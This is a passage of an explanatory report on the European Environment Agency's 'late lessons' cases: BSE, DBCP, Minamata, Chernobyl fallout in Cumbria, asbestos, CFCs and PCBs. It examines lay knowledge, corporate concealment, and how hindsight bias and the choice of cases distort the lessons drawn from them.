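total deaths = deaths so far ÷ share of eventual deaths that have already happened

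Suppose 50 people have died. The final total will be 100 if those are half of all the deaths, or 100,000 if they are only one in 2,000. The death figures from the first few years fitted either possibility.

Valleron's group narrowed the range by using patients' ages. It assumed that susceptibility falls steeply after age 15 and that all infections occurred in the 1980s, which implied an incubation period of about 17 years. Members of the group reported in *Epidemiological evidence of higher susceptibility to vCJD in the young* that their prediction of a peak in 2001–2002 agreed with the observed cases, which had reached 139 in Britain by June 2003. The prediction succeeded partly by luck, since other researchers had made different and equally plausible assumptions.

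Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease has killed 178 people in Britain so far, according to the National CJD Research and Surveillance Unit. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports no new British case since 2016. People ate many infected cattle, so the low number of deaths probably means that BSE does not pass easily from cattle to people. Officials were thus right that the risk to any one person was small, although they had no good evidence for it at the time.

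A later wave of variant CJD deaths is still possible. People inherit one of two variants, M or V, from each parent at one point in the gene for the prion protein. Every variant CJD patient tested had two copies of M until 2015, when doctors identified a patient with one copy of each variant. About half the British population has this combination, and some people with it developed kuru, another prion disease, more than 50 years after infection. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) estimated that such a wave, together with infections from blood transfusions, might peak at about 11 cases a year, with a plausible range from 1 to 65.

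Surveys of tissue from routine operations do not settle the matter. *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population* cites one that found abnormal prion protein in about 1 in 2,000 appendices, which would mean more than 30,000 people if the rate held across the whole country. But a later survey also found the protein in a few appendices removed before 1980, and in some from people born after 1996, when exposure should have been very low. Some of these results may therefore be unrelated to BSE, and many carriers may never fall ill.

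### The Phillips verdict

The Phillips inquiry described BSE as a known hazard to cattle and an unknown hazard to humans. According to The Independent, the inquiry judged Wilesmith's explanation "reasonable, but wrong" and said it gave "unwarranted reassurance" that people would not catch the disease. The inquiry found that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote. But the inquiry described the government's approach to information as one "whose object was sedation", and called the campaign to reassure the public a mistake.

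van Zwanenberg and Millstone are harsher. Phillips concluded that the ministry had not favoured farmers over consumers, and they find this difficult to reconcile with the inquiry's own evidence. They have the better argument about the first 20 months, when officials repeatedly cited exports and public spending as reasons not to act. But a minister can sincerely believe that a risk is small and still exaggerate how much scientists know about it, so the evidence does not refute Phillips on the question of lying.

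The ministry's own papers show that officials identified the risk to humans and judged it acceptably small, contrary to Aldy and Viscusi's claim in *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows* (2012) that officials failed to identify it. Ministers later told the public that there was no risk.

### Could anyone have thought of it earlier?

Ignorance is a better description of the period before 1986. When renderers first turned animal remains into feed, around 1900, nobody had shown that scrapie was infectious. French researchers did that in 1936. The case was one of full societal ignorance when the practice began, because nobody could have worked out that the feed would spread a brain disease among cattle, let alone that people would catch it from beef.

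Much of the relevant evidence had been published by the late 1970s. In the 1930s, a vaccine made from sheep brain had given many sheep scrapie even though its makers had treated it with formalin, so vets knew that the agent was hard to destroy. Farmed mink had caught a similar disease, apparently from their feed. In the mid-1970s, American officials barred animals with scrapie from both human food and animal feed, partly because of a possible link between infected meat and the human disease CJD.

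In 1985 mink on a Wisconsin farm fell ill, and their owner said he had fed them mostly dairy cows and no sheep. Richard Marsh, who investigated the outbreak, asked in a 1986 conference paper whether cattle had an unknown disease like scrapie. Nobody seems to have connected these findings and proposed that feed could cause an epidemic in cattle that would then spread to people, although that chain of events was conceivable by about 1980.

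British decision-makers could have read most of this research. From late 1986 the agriculture ministry had the relevant knowledge and suspected that BSE could endanger people. The Department of Health remained unaware of the danger until March 1988 because the ministry had not told it. This was institutional ignorance, which the ministry could have ended by writing to the department.

It is less clear that acting on the earlier knowledge would have prevented the epidemic. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone suggest that American-style restrictions might have done so if BSE came from scrapie. If Phillips was right that it did not, removing sick sheep would have made little difference. In 1979 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended minimum standards for rendering because of the danger from germs in general, but the incoming government dropped the plan. Standards strict enough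 for ordinary bacteria would probably not have destroyed prions. A ban on feeding cattle to cattle would have prevented the epidemic wherever the disease came from, but before 1986 few people had a particular reason to ask for one.

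## Did workers and local people notice the harm before experts did?

In several cases, workers and local people noticed the harm first. Before any doctor had studied them, workers at a Californian pesticide plant realised that few of them were fathering children. Fishing families at Minamata in Japan saw their cats fall ill about three years before doctors reported the same disease in people. Both harms were nearby, easy to see and fairly quick to appear, but it took scientists to work out which chemical was responsible in each case.

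In its eighth lesson, the European Environment Agency advises regulators to use lay knowledge (what workers, users and residents know from experience) along with specialist expertise. The editors' main reason is that workers and residents see how people actually use a technology, while a risk assessor may know only how they are supposed to use it. Lay people are also less likely to share a profession's blind spots. The editors don't claim that lay people know more than experts or care more about the environment, and they say lay claims need as much scrutiny as expert ones.

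### The pesticide workers who were not having children

American companies introduced DBCP (dibromochloropropane) in 1955 to kill nematodes, worms that damage pineapples, bananas and other crops. *The pesticide DBCP and male infertility*, by Bingham and Monforton, describes how several men at an Occidental Chemical plant in Lathrop, California, told each other over lunch in 1977 that they were worried about not having children. Their wives had already seen doctors, so the men began to suspect that they were the ones with the problem. Their union arranged sperm tests. Darney (2023), in *Do environmental contaminants including endocrine disruptors impair human sperm production and fertility*, instead credits the wives, who found that they were all having trouble getting pregnant.

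Whorton, Krauss and colleagues (1977), in *Infertility in Male Pesticide Workers*, then studied everyone in the plant's agricultural chemicals division. Eleven of the 36 men had had vasectomies. Of the other 25, 14 had few or no sperm, and the count depended closely on how long a man had worked there:

| Sperm count (millions per millilitre) | Number of men | Time in the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less (nine men had none) | 11 | At least 3 years, average 8 years |
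| 10 to 30 | 3 | 1 to 3 years |
| 40 or more | 11 | 3 months or less, average 1 month |

Chance cannot explain this. If one man in a hundred normally has no sperm, the probability of finding nine or more such men among 25 is about 2 in a trillion.

The affected men felt well and had normal testosterone, so a man could discover the harm only by trying to have a child. One couple's difficulty would not have stood out, since many couples have trouble conceiving. The men noticed a pattern because they worked together and talked about the problem. But they could not tell which chemical was responsible, because the plant handled about a hundred. Whorton and his co-authors suspected DBCP because toxicologists had already shown that it damaged the testes of rats, guinea pigs and rabbits.

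Shell and Dow, which manufactured DBCP, had results by 1958 showing that it damaged rats' testes. When rats breathed air with 10 parts per million of DBCP, the testes of most males shrank to half their normal size, and at 20 parts per million all the males were sterile. The toxicologists published their findings in 1961 and recommended a workplace limit of 1 part per million. Around 1960 one of them, Charles Hine, joked at a party that they had found a male contraceptive. The label did not mention damage to the testes, and nobody monitored the workers' fertility. The air at Lathrop contained only about 0.4 parts per million, although the men may also have absorbed DBCP through their skin.

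The workers were therefore the first to notice the harm in people, but about 19 years after the companies had seen it in rats. American regulators also knew of the animal results when they approved DBCP in 1961. The people who decided to expose the workers knew of the danger, which the workers did not, but had assumed without testing that a lower dose was safe.

Once the men's results were known, the union petitioned for a stricter limit on 23 August 1977, and the American workplace safety agency issued an emergency standard 17 days later. The final limit was 1 part per billion, a thousandth of the old recommendation. But banana growers in Central America and the Philippines kept using DBCP into the mid-1980s, and tens of thousands of plantation workers later claimed that it had harmed them. In 1993, medical tests on 28 Panamanian banana workers found damaged sperm in 25. Containers exported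 to Central America had labels in English, with no warning about sterility. Plantation workers may have noticed the same pattern the men at Lathrop did, but probably few had a union that could arrange laboratory tests and phone a senior official in Washington.

### Minamata

The Chisso chemical company discharged waste into the sea at Minamata, in south-western Japan. Local fishermen first asked for compensation around 1925, and the company paid them a small sum on condition that they never complained again. The fishermen knew that barnacles did not grow on boats moored near the waste outlet and that fish could not live in the water from it. Yorifuji, Tsuda and Harada report in the European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease* that the factory dismissed such observations as "not scientific, not supported by data". But the fishing cooperative had records, which show that the catch fell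 from an average of 459 tonnes in 1950–1953 to 96 tonnes in 1956.

Minamata's fishermen first complained about the factory before 1932, when it began making acetaldehyde. Methylmercury, the poison that later made Minamata famous, was a by-product of that process. The fishermen were right that the factory was harming their fishery, but some other waste must have caused the early damage.

Around 1953 the local cats, which ate a lot of fish, began to stagger, drool and have convulsions. By August 1954 so many had died in one village that a newspaper reported a plague of mice. In the spring of 1956 two small sisters began to slur their speech and have trouble walking, and doctors at the company's hospital reported an unknown disease on 1 May. The doctors first suspected an infection because neighbours were falling ill together. They put patients in an isolation ward, and health officials disinfected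 their homes.

Researchers from Kumamoto University soon showed that the disease was not an infection. *Lessons From an Early-stage Epidemiological Study of Minamata Disease* (Yorifuji, 2020) describes how they compared 40 households with patients and 68 neighbouring households without. The odds of eating fish from the bay almost every day were about 27 times as high in the affected households. By November 1956 the researchers were blaming contaminated fish, and said the factory's waste was probably responsible. They identified methylmercury in 1959 and found out in 1962 how the factory produced it. The government accepted the explanation in 1968, a few months after Chisso had stopped making acetaldehyde.

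Fishing families noticed the harm, survey researchers traced it to the fish, and laboratory scientists identified the chemical. Yorifuji argues that officials should have acted after the survey, since people can stop eating fish from a bay without knowing which chemical is in them. This seems right, and the same reasoning would have justified at least testing the fish when the cats fell ill.

A mother in Minamata suspected that mercury could poison a child in the womb before most doctors did. In 1961 Masazumi Harada, a young doctor, met her two sons, who had identical symptoms. Doctors had diagnosed the younger boy with cerebral palsy because he had been ill from birth and had never eaten fish. His mother thought he had absorbed mercury from fish she ate while pregnant. Harada put this down to her ignorance of medicine, since doctors believed that the placenta kept poisons out. Autopsies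 of two infants proved her right, and in December 1962 officials recognised 17 children as having been poisoned in the womb. Shoji Kitamura of Kumamoto University had also raised the possibility in 1959.

People at Minamata also had reasons to keep quiet. Chisso employed about a fifth of the city's workers in 1960, and other residents shunned the patients. Some people hid their symptoms, so even a regulator who listened to local people would not have heard about every case.

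### How the work is really done

Lay people can also know that a safety rule is failing before anyone is known to have been harmed. The European Environment Agency reports that many British slaughterhouses broke the 1989 BSE rules on offal and that inspectors did not tell regulators. Slaughterhouse workers apparently knew more about this than the government's senior advisers. But the workers or their employers were breaking the rules, so they were unlikely to volunteer the information. Unannounced inspections would probably have worked better than consultation.

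The best-known academic study of lay knowledge is Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), about sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the Cumbrian hills. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there and said the ban would last three weeks. Its scientists expected the caesium to become locked in the soil, as it does in clay. But upland soils are acid and peaty, so the grass kept taking up caesium and the sheep kept eating it. Britain did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

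The farmers had not detected the caesium, which requires instruments, but they knew about sheep. Officials suggested keeping the animals on the less contaminated valley grass, but the farmers knew that there was too little of it and that overgrazing would damage it for later years. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test a mineral that might bind the caesium. The farmers warned that hill sheep used to roaming would not thrive in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

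Many farmers also suspected some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where there had been a serious fire in 1957. Scientists at first insisted it came from Chernobyl, but later accepted that about half was older, from weapons tests and the fire. The farmers were partly right, although their suspicion rested more on distrust of Sellafield than on evidence about caesium.

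In 2002, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans objected to treating Wynne's study as support for lay opinion in general. They argued that the farmers were experts on hill sheep without formal qualifications. This correction is fair and makes the case for consulting the farmers easier to defend. A regulator needs to ask who has relevant experience on each question. For example, a Cumbrian farmer's view of how sheep graze deserves more weight than the same farmer's view of where an isotope came from.

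### Healthy pensioners and cancer clusters

Experience can also mislead people. Some asbestos workers pointed to the healthy pensioners at their company's Christmas party as evidence that the dust was harmless, a mistake the European Environment Agency calls the "pensioners' party fallacy". If asbestos had killed 30 of 100 former workers and left another 10 too ill to go out, the remaining 60 could still come to the party and look well. The guests at a safe factory's party would look much the same, so the party is no evidence either way. Experts can make a similar mistake, as Merewether and Price did when they looked for asbestosis only among people still at work.

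The opposite error is to see a cause where there is only chance. Suppose a country has 10,000 towns and no local causes of cancer, and people count the cases of 20 types of cancer in each town. If they call a total unusual when chance would produce it 1 per cent of the time, they will find about 2,000 unusual totals. Residents of those towns would have good reason to worry, even though their towns had no local cause of cancer.

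*Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 official investigations of suspected cancer clusters in American communities since 1990, covering 567 reported excesses of cancer. Investigators confirmed a higher rate in 72 of these, or 13 per cent. They linked three to a suspected exposure, with varying confidence, and found a clear cause only once.

These figures don't show that the other communities were wrong about a local hazard. In Woburn, Massachusetts, where several children had leukaemia, researchers estimated that the odds of the disease were about eight times as high if the mother might have drunk contaminated water during pregnancy. But with so few children, the data were compatible with anything from 0.7 to 95 times. *Cancer Cluster Investigations* (Goodman, LaKind and colleagues, 2014) gives other reasons why investigations fail. Most cancers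 take decades to develop, and by then many of the people exposed have moved away and others have moved in. Residents also tend to draw the boundary of a cluster around the patients they know about, which can make an ordinary rate look high. The review excluded workplace clusters, which are more informative because the people share an exposure and employers may have records of who worked where. Its results therefore give little reason to doubt the DBCP workers.

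Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, is a mixed case. A chemical company had buried about 20,000 tonnes of waste there by 1953, and a school and houses were later built on and around the site. By the late 1970s residents were complaining of fumes and of chemicals seeping into their basements. Lois Gibbs, whose son had fallen ill at the school, went door to door in 1978 asking about illness. The state declared an emergency that August, and the authorities eventually relocated more than 800 families. The residents were right about the chemicals, but their fears about disease are harder to assess. Later state research found no overall excess of cancer among former residents, though it did find somewhat more birth defects than expected among some of their children.

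### What people are able to notice

People are most likely to notice a harm if they know what is normal and can see the change for themselves. The fishermen at Minamata knew how healthy cats behave, and the oyster growers at Arcachon knew what a shell should look like. The harm also has to be common enough for them to encounter it. A disease that affects one in a thousand people will probably not appear among 200 people who know each other, so specialists who saw many patients, such as McBride with thalidomide and Sleggs with mesothelioma, were better placed to recognise rare conditions.

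Lay knowledge could not have revealed the danger in two of the clearest examples of ignorance in the agency's volumes. Nobody could have noticed the loss of ozone without instruments. Patients and their families could see mesothelioma, but they could hardly have linked it to work done forty years earlier, because their former workmates had scattered and most of those exposed had not developed the disease.

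Lay knowledge has limits, but it can reveal an effect that nobody has thought to test for. Families at Minamata could see that something was wrong with their cats without any theory about mercury, and users and families have reported harm from chatbots without needing to know how the software works.

Lay people have occasionally suggested a cause even when the harm appeared long after the exposure. Howard Ulfelder, one of the Boston doctors who linked DES to vaginal cancer, said the idea came from a patient's mother, who asked whether the drug she had taken during pregnancy could be responsible. He did not take it seriously at first, but when another young woman came in with the same cancer, he asked her mother about DES.

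## How much of the harm came from not knowing, and how much from not acting?

For asbestos and CFCs, more of the harm probably came from not acting, because companies produced most of each substance after someone had proposed its worst effect. About 82 per cent of the asbestos mined between 1900 and 2007 was mined after 1960, and about 63 per cent of the two main CFCs was made after 1974. For PCBs, roughly half of production came before that point and half after. By contrast, nearly all use of DES in American pregnancies came before anyone had published evidence that it could cause cancer in daughters.

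### Production before and after the first proposal

Each figure in the table is the amount produced by the end of the year in which someone proposed the effect, divided by the total. For example, the asbestos figure is 32.9 ÷ 187.6, or about 18 per cent.

| | Effect and year | Made by then (million tonnes) | Total (million tonnes) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Mesothelioma, 1960 | 32.9 | 187.6 (to 2007) | 18% | 82% |
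| CFC-11 and CFC-12 | Ozone loss, 1974 | 7.5 | 20.1 (to 2000) | 37% | 63% |
| PCBs | Build-up in wildlife, 1966 | 0.6 to 0.75 (rough estimate) | 1.33 | About half | About half |

The asbestos figures are sums of the yearly world production listed in the U.S. Geological Survey's *Asbestos Statistics* (2008). The data for the earliest years cover only two or three countries and leave out South Africa. But even if true production before 1913 was ten times the recorded amount, the share produced by 1960 would rise only to about 20 per cent. *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003* (Virta, 2006) gives a total for a slightly shorter period that agrees with the yearly figures to within 2 per cent.

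The CFC figures come from *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production* by AFEAS, a research programme funded by the manufacturers, and cover only the companies that reported to it. Including the three less common CFCs in AFEAS's table would raise the later share to between 64 and 69 per cent.

The PCB row is much less exact. *Towards a global historical emission inventory for selected PCB congeners* (Breivik, Sweetman and colleagues, 2007) estimates total production at 1.33 million tonnes, with a peak in 1970. If production rose linearly from 1929 to that peak and then fell linearly to zero in 1990, 44 per cent of the total was made after 1966. If production instead grew by 7 per cent a year until the peak, followed by the same decline, the share was 55 per cent.

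### Choosing a later date

A first proposal is not yet a sufficient reason to ban something. Wagner's study of mesothelioma had no comparison group, and in 1974 the case against CFCs was a calculation. Using other dates for asbestos and CFCs shows how much this matters:

| | Starting point | Share made afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1930: official study of asbestosis | 98% |
| Asbestos | 1955: Doll's study of lung cancer | 88% |
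| Asbestos | 1964: most experts accept the link with mesothelioma | 77% |
| CFCs | 1985: British paper on the ozone hole | 26% |
| CFCs | 1987: flights into the ozone hole, Montreal Protocol | 18% |

For asbestos, it makes little difference which date we choose for when the harm was known, because world production kept rising until 1977. More than three-quarters of the total was produced after experts agreed on the danger, so waiting for their agreement does not explain most of the production. The United States did better, using about half of its asbestos after 1960, according to Virta. But it did not fully ban imports of the raw fibre until May 2024, according to a 2026 U.S. Geological Survey summary.

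With CFCs, the answer depends almost entirely on how much proof one thinks governments needed. Governments and companies did respond in part before 1985, by cutting the use that was easiest to replace, spray cans, but they let other uses grow. Production of the two main CFCs fell by 26 per cent between 1974 and 1982. AFEAS's tables of *Production and Atmospheric Release* show that sales for spray cans and similar uses halved in that period, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Sales for refrigeration and insulating foam, however, more than doubled between 1974 and 1987, from about 200,000 to 470,000 tonnes a year, and total production returned almost to its 1974 level.

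### Tonnes made and harm done

Production is a good guide to exposure for CFCs, because most uses let the gas escape quickly. *Production and Atmospheric Release* estimates that 91 per cent of the CFC-12 made by the end of 1974 was already in the air. Production is a poor guide for PCBs, since Breivik and colleagues, who modelled 22 of the compounds, estimated that only 1.3 to 11.8 per cent of the amount made had reached the air by 2005, while 13 to 16.5 per cent was still in use. The damage done by a tonne of asbestos can also depend heavily on whether someone sprays it onto steel beams or sets it in cement.

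Some of the later production would have been hard to avoid, because the alternatives were worse or did not exist. The OECD's *Protection of the Environment by Control of Polychlorinated Biphenyls* found in the early 1970s that users could replace PCBs except where they needed a fluid that insulated well and would not burn. But prompt action could also have prevented some of the harm from material that companies made before they knew it was harmful. Asbestos installed in 1950 could still injure a builder in 1980, and a transformer filled with PCBs in 1960 could leak for decades.

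### DES after the 1953 trial

No central count exists of the pregnancies in which doctors prescribed DES, so the split has to be a guess. American use ran from about 1940 to 1971, which gives 13 years before the Chicago trial found no benefit and 18 years after it. If yearly use halved after the trial, the later share is

(18 × 0.5) ÷ (13 + 18 × 0.5) ≈ 41 per cent

If it fell to a quarter, the share is 26 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, because few women can have taken DES for this purpose in the early 1940s.

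Stopping the drug in 1953 would have protected everyone exposed after that, but not the young women in the Boston study, who were born between 1946 and 1951. The harm from the later exposures came partly from not knowing and partly from not acting, because doctors did not know about the cancer but could have known that the drug did not work.

### What companies knew and kept to themselves

Some decision-makers knew more than the public did. In 1935 the editor of the American trade magazine *Asbestos* asked to print something about asbestosis. Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at its larger competitor Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that the disease should get as little publicity as possible. Their letters became public through lawsuits in the 1970s.

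In 1936 these two companies and several others began paying for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that they could decide whether to publish the results. Leroy Gardner, who ran the laboratory, reported to them in 1943 that he had found lung tumours in nine of 11 mice that had breathed long asbestos fibres. He knew the evidence was weak because he had no proper comparison group, and he wanted to repeat the experiment. He died in 1946. The companies then had the references to cancer removed from the report, which was published in 1951.

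Workers did not always learn their diagnoses. In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a Johns-Manville doctor in Canada, advised against telling men that their X-rays showed early asbestosis as long as they felt well. He argued that they could live and work in peace and that the company would benefit from their experience.

These documents are about asbestosis and lung cancer. They don't show that any company suspected mesothelioma before Wagner did, so the conclusion that no one had conceived of mesothelioma in 1931 still stands. But they make it harder to excuse the decades of heavy exposure that caused it.

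Monsanto's papers on PCBs were written after Jensen's discovery. In August 1969 someone at a company meeting wrote down the options. One was to go out of business, and another was to "sell the hell out of them as long as we can". A committee set up to deal with the problem recorded continued sales and profits among its aims. In February 1970, when sales staff were about to offer customers replacement products, a manager warned them that the company could not "afford to lose one dollar of business".

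The notes are damning evidence of motive, but by 1969 journals had already reported that PCBs were widespread in wildlife. Monsanto was more secretive about local pollution. In 1966 a biologist it had hired put fish into a creek near its PCB plant in Anniston, Alabama, and they died within four minutes, but the company did not tell the residents. In 2002 a jury found it liable on several counts, including suppression of the truth.

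By 1976, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported on PCBs, Monsanto sold them only for nominally closed electrical equipment. It had still made about 18,000 tonnes a year over the four years before the report. In 1972, the OECD had found that five of the six PCB manufacturers in its member countries were already limiting production to a few approved uses.

Concealment is not societal ignorance, because somebody has the knowledge, but it fits the wording of the European Environment Agency's definition of institutional ignorance. The agency's remedy, better communication, assumes that the people with the information would share it if asked. A water chemist would probably have explained the danger of MTBE, but asking Johns-Manville's lawyer would have achieved nothing. The remedies for concealment are a legal duty to report findings, penalties for hiding them, and research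 that the manufacturer does not control.

Withholding a weak finding can also keep everyone else ignorant for longer. If the companies had published Gardner's result in 1943, another laboratory could have repeated the experiment with a proper comparison group and might have produced stronger evidence.

### Why action came late

The European Environment Agency lists corporate opposition first among the barriers to earlier action. In the business chapter of its 2013 volume, Le Menestrel and Rode found that in virtually every case companies thought it profitable to carry on. Other people bore most of the costs of the harm, and insurance could cover much of what the companies had to pay.

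Long latency strengthens this motive. A manager who discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year will treat a claim of $1 million in forty years, the average delay for mesothelioma, as a cost of about $142,000 today:

1,000,000 ÷ 1.05⁴⁰ ≈ 142,000

By then the manager will also have retired. Politicians think even less far ahead, because the losses from a ban come before the next election and most of the benefits come long after it.

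Regulators often depended on the industries they regulated. Makers of leaded petrol had a near-monopoly on research into its health effects from 1925 until the 1970s, so officials had little other evidence. The geochemist Clair Patterson told the US Congress in 1966 that health agencies violated their duty when they worked with industry to decide whether the public was in danger. Governments have also paid for much less research on hazards than on products. According to the European Environment Agency, the EU spent €28.5 billion over two decades on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, but only about 3 per cent of that went to studying possible harm.

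Sunk investment was another obstacle. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, the final chapter of the 2013 volume, argues that asbestos, CFCs and PCBs each had a near-monopoly in their main uses. Their low prices left out the cost of the harm, which discouraged anyone from developing substitutes, and the lack of substitutes then became a reason not to act.

The agency also thinks that officials asked for too much proof. Scientists try hard to avoid claiming an effect that isn't real, so they want strong evidence before they accept a cause. A government has to consider the cost of waiting as well. If *p* is the probability that a substance is harmful, *H* the harm that a control would prevent and *C* the cost of the control, then acting is worthwhile on average when

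*p* × *H* > *C*

If the possible harm is twenty times the cost of preventing it, a probability of harm above 5 per cent is enough to justify acting. The agency adds that, unlike a cancer, a restriction that proves unnecessary can be reversed.

### How good was the early evidence?

But officials had to estimate *p* and *H* from evidence that was often weak and contested. In the early 1980s, forecasts of ozone loss were getting smaller. Jensen's first finding showed that eagles contained PCBs, but not that the PCBs were harming them. Some experienced pathologists doubted that mesothelioma existed. Le Menestrel and Rode themselves warn that blaming business with hindsight may not be constructive, because companies face conflicting pressures.

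Governments also moved quickly when the evidence was striking. According to the European Environment Agency, four to seven cases were enough to bring prompt action on DES, on DBCP and on vinyl chloride, which is used to make PVC plastic and gave some workers a rare liver cancer. Profits were at stake in these cases too, so profit alone cannot explain the delays in others. Weak evidence probably explains a good part of the delay over CFCs before 1985 and some of the delay over PCBs in the late 1960s.

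Ignorance explains much less of the harm from asbestos, because British officials had known since 1930 that it could kill. Thin early evidence is also a weak excuse for the asbestos companies, because they had helped to keep it thin.

Tee Guidotti, writing about the metal beryllium in the agency's volume, suggests why companies rarely change course on their own. Fear and the risk of loss commit them early to defending the product, and each year of sales adds to what they would owe if they admitted the harm. He proposes forgiving some past liability to make it easier for them to change course. That might lead companies to disclose hidden findings sooner, but the people already injured would bear part of the cost.

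## Do hindsight and the choice of cases distort the lesson?

Hindsight and the choice of cases can both distort the lesson. Hindsight makes old clues look clearer than they were, so people who know the outcome tend to see neglect where there was ignorance. The European Environment Agency also chose most of its cases because they had ended in harm. These cases can show that technologies sometimes have serious effects nobody thought of, but not how often this happens or what share of early warnings prove true.

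### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested for it on Israeli students in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three experiments.

In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as fact, which for three of them was false. With about 20 students in each group, the average answers were:

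| Outcome | Students not told the outcome | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four events, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students thought an outcome was more likely if they believed it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

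The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, on a scale from 1 to 7. One fact, that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, seemed more relevant to students who believed the British had won. They rated it 5.8 on average, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 among those who did not know the outcome.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. In the third, 94 students tried to guess how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered. Neither instruction helped much. The average difference was 9.2 points in the second experiment and 8.7 in the third, and chance could explain both small reductions.

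Later research supports the effect but suggests it is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome would give it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who don't know it would. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions.

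Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of such attempts, lists a successful one from 2021 with 890 participants and two more recent failures. Two failures don't outweigh about a hundred earlier studies. But only 12 of the 95 studies that Guilbault and colleagues combined were unpublished, so the true average effect may be smaller than they found.

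### Old clues in the case histories

The agency asked its authors to judge past decisions by "the spirit of the times". Fischhoff gave students a similar instruction in the second experiment, where it helped little, and the agency's request probably helped about as little. Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was just as large in studies that tried to reduce it as in studies that did not.

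Authors who had taken part in the events may also have misremembered what they expected at the time. In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Afterwards, when participants believed something had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

Evidence recorded before the outcome was known, such as Dütsch's 1969 list of stratospheric reactions or Berger's breeding test of a sedative, protects against hindsight bias better than intending to avoid it.

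The judgement that people could have foreseen DDT's build-up in food chains by 1945 is less secure, because it rests on no single document of this kind. Someone who already knew the outcome put the published facts together. The same is true of the claim that someone could have predicted an epidemic like BSE by about 1980. Fischhoff's students all had the same short passage, but a historian also chooses which facts to include, so hindsight bias could be larger here than in the experiments.

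If hindsight has affected these histories, some of what looks like neglect was ignorance. That would strengthen the agency's first lesson and weaken its complaints that officials acted slowly. Fischhoff warns in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that people who see the past as free of surprises could be unprepared for the many surprises of the future.

### "Nobody could have known"

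Companies and officials have a reason to make the opposite mistake, treating a foreseeable harm as unforeseeable, because that makes them harder to blame. Under the European Union's 1985 product liability directive, for example, a producer must compensate people injured by a defective product even if it was not careless. But in most member states, the producer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect when it sold the product. Lawyers call this the "state of the art" or development risks defence. The EU kept this defence when it revised the directive in 2024.

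In 1997 the European Court of Justice ruled that a producer is held to the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what its industry normally knew. An adviser to the court gave an example of inaccessible knowledge: a study published only in Chinese in a regional journal in Manchuria, which nobody could expect a European company to find. In the terms used for the agency's cases, a producer can be excused for societal ignorance but usually not for institutional ignorance.

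Asbestos companies made a similar argument to the Supreme Court of New Jersey in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), saying that doctors had not recognised the danger to insulation workers until the 1960s. The workers replied that the companies had known, or should have known, since the 1930s. The court refused to allow the defence. It thought a trial about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier would confuse juries, and that the companies should bear the cost of unknown dangers because they had profited from the product. Two years later, in a case about an antibiotic that discoloured children's teeth, the same court let the manufacturer argue that it could not have known about the danger, but required it to prove this.

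Putting the burden of proof on the company makes sense because it has the files. But a company that suppresses research can lower the standard by which a court later judges it. If Gardner's 1943 results on tumours in mice had stayed secret, a historian relying on the published literature would have underestimated what was known at the time. A single letter or laboratory report could therefore still correct a claim that nobody had thought of a harm.

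Courts can also be too hard on experts. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein et al., 2016) discusses the conviction of Italian earthquake experts in 2012, three years after an earthquake killed more than 300 people in L'Aquila. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. The case is not purely an example of hindsight bias, because prosecutors accused the experts of giving false reassurance, and a court can assess that charge without assuming that anyone could have predicted the earthquake.

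### Cases that all ended badly

The agency took advice on which hazards to include in its 2013 volume from the volume's editors, an advisory board and its scientific committee. It also consulted the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental and occupational health specialists that Selikoff helped to found. These advisers were well placed to suggest instructive disasters, but a set of disasters is not a sample of new technologies, so it cannot show how well a warning sign predicts harm.

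An invented example shows why. Suppose that industry introduces 1,000 new chemicals. Ten of them cause serious harm that nobody had thought of, and all ten are persistent. Someone who studies only those ten will find the warning sign every time. Its value depends on how many of the other 990 are persistent too:

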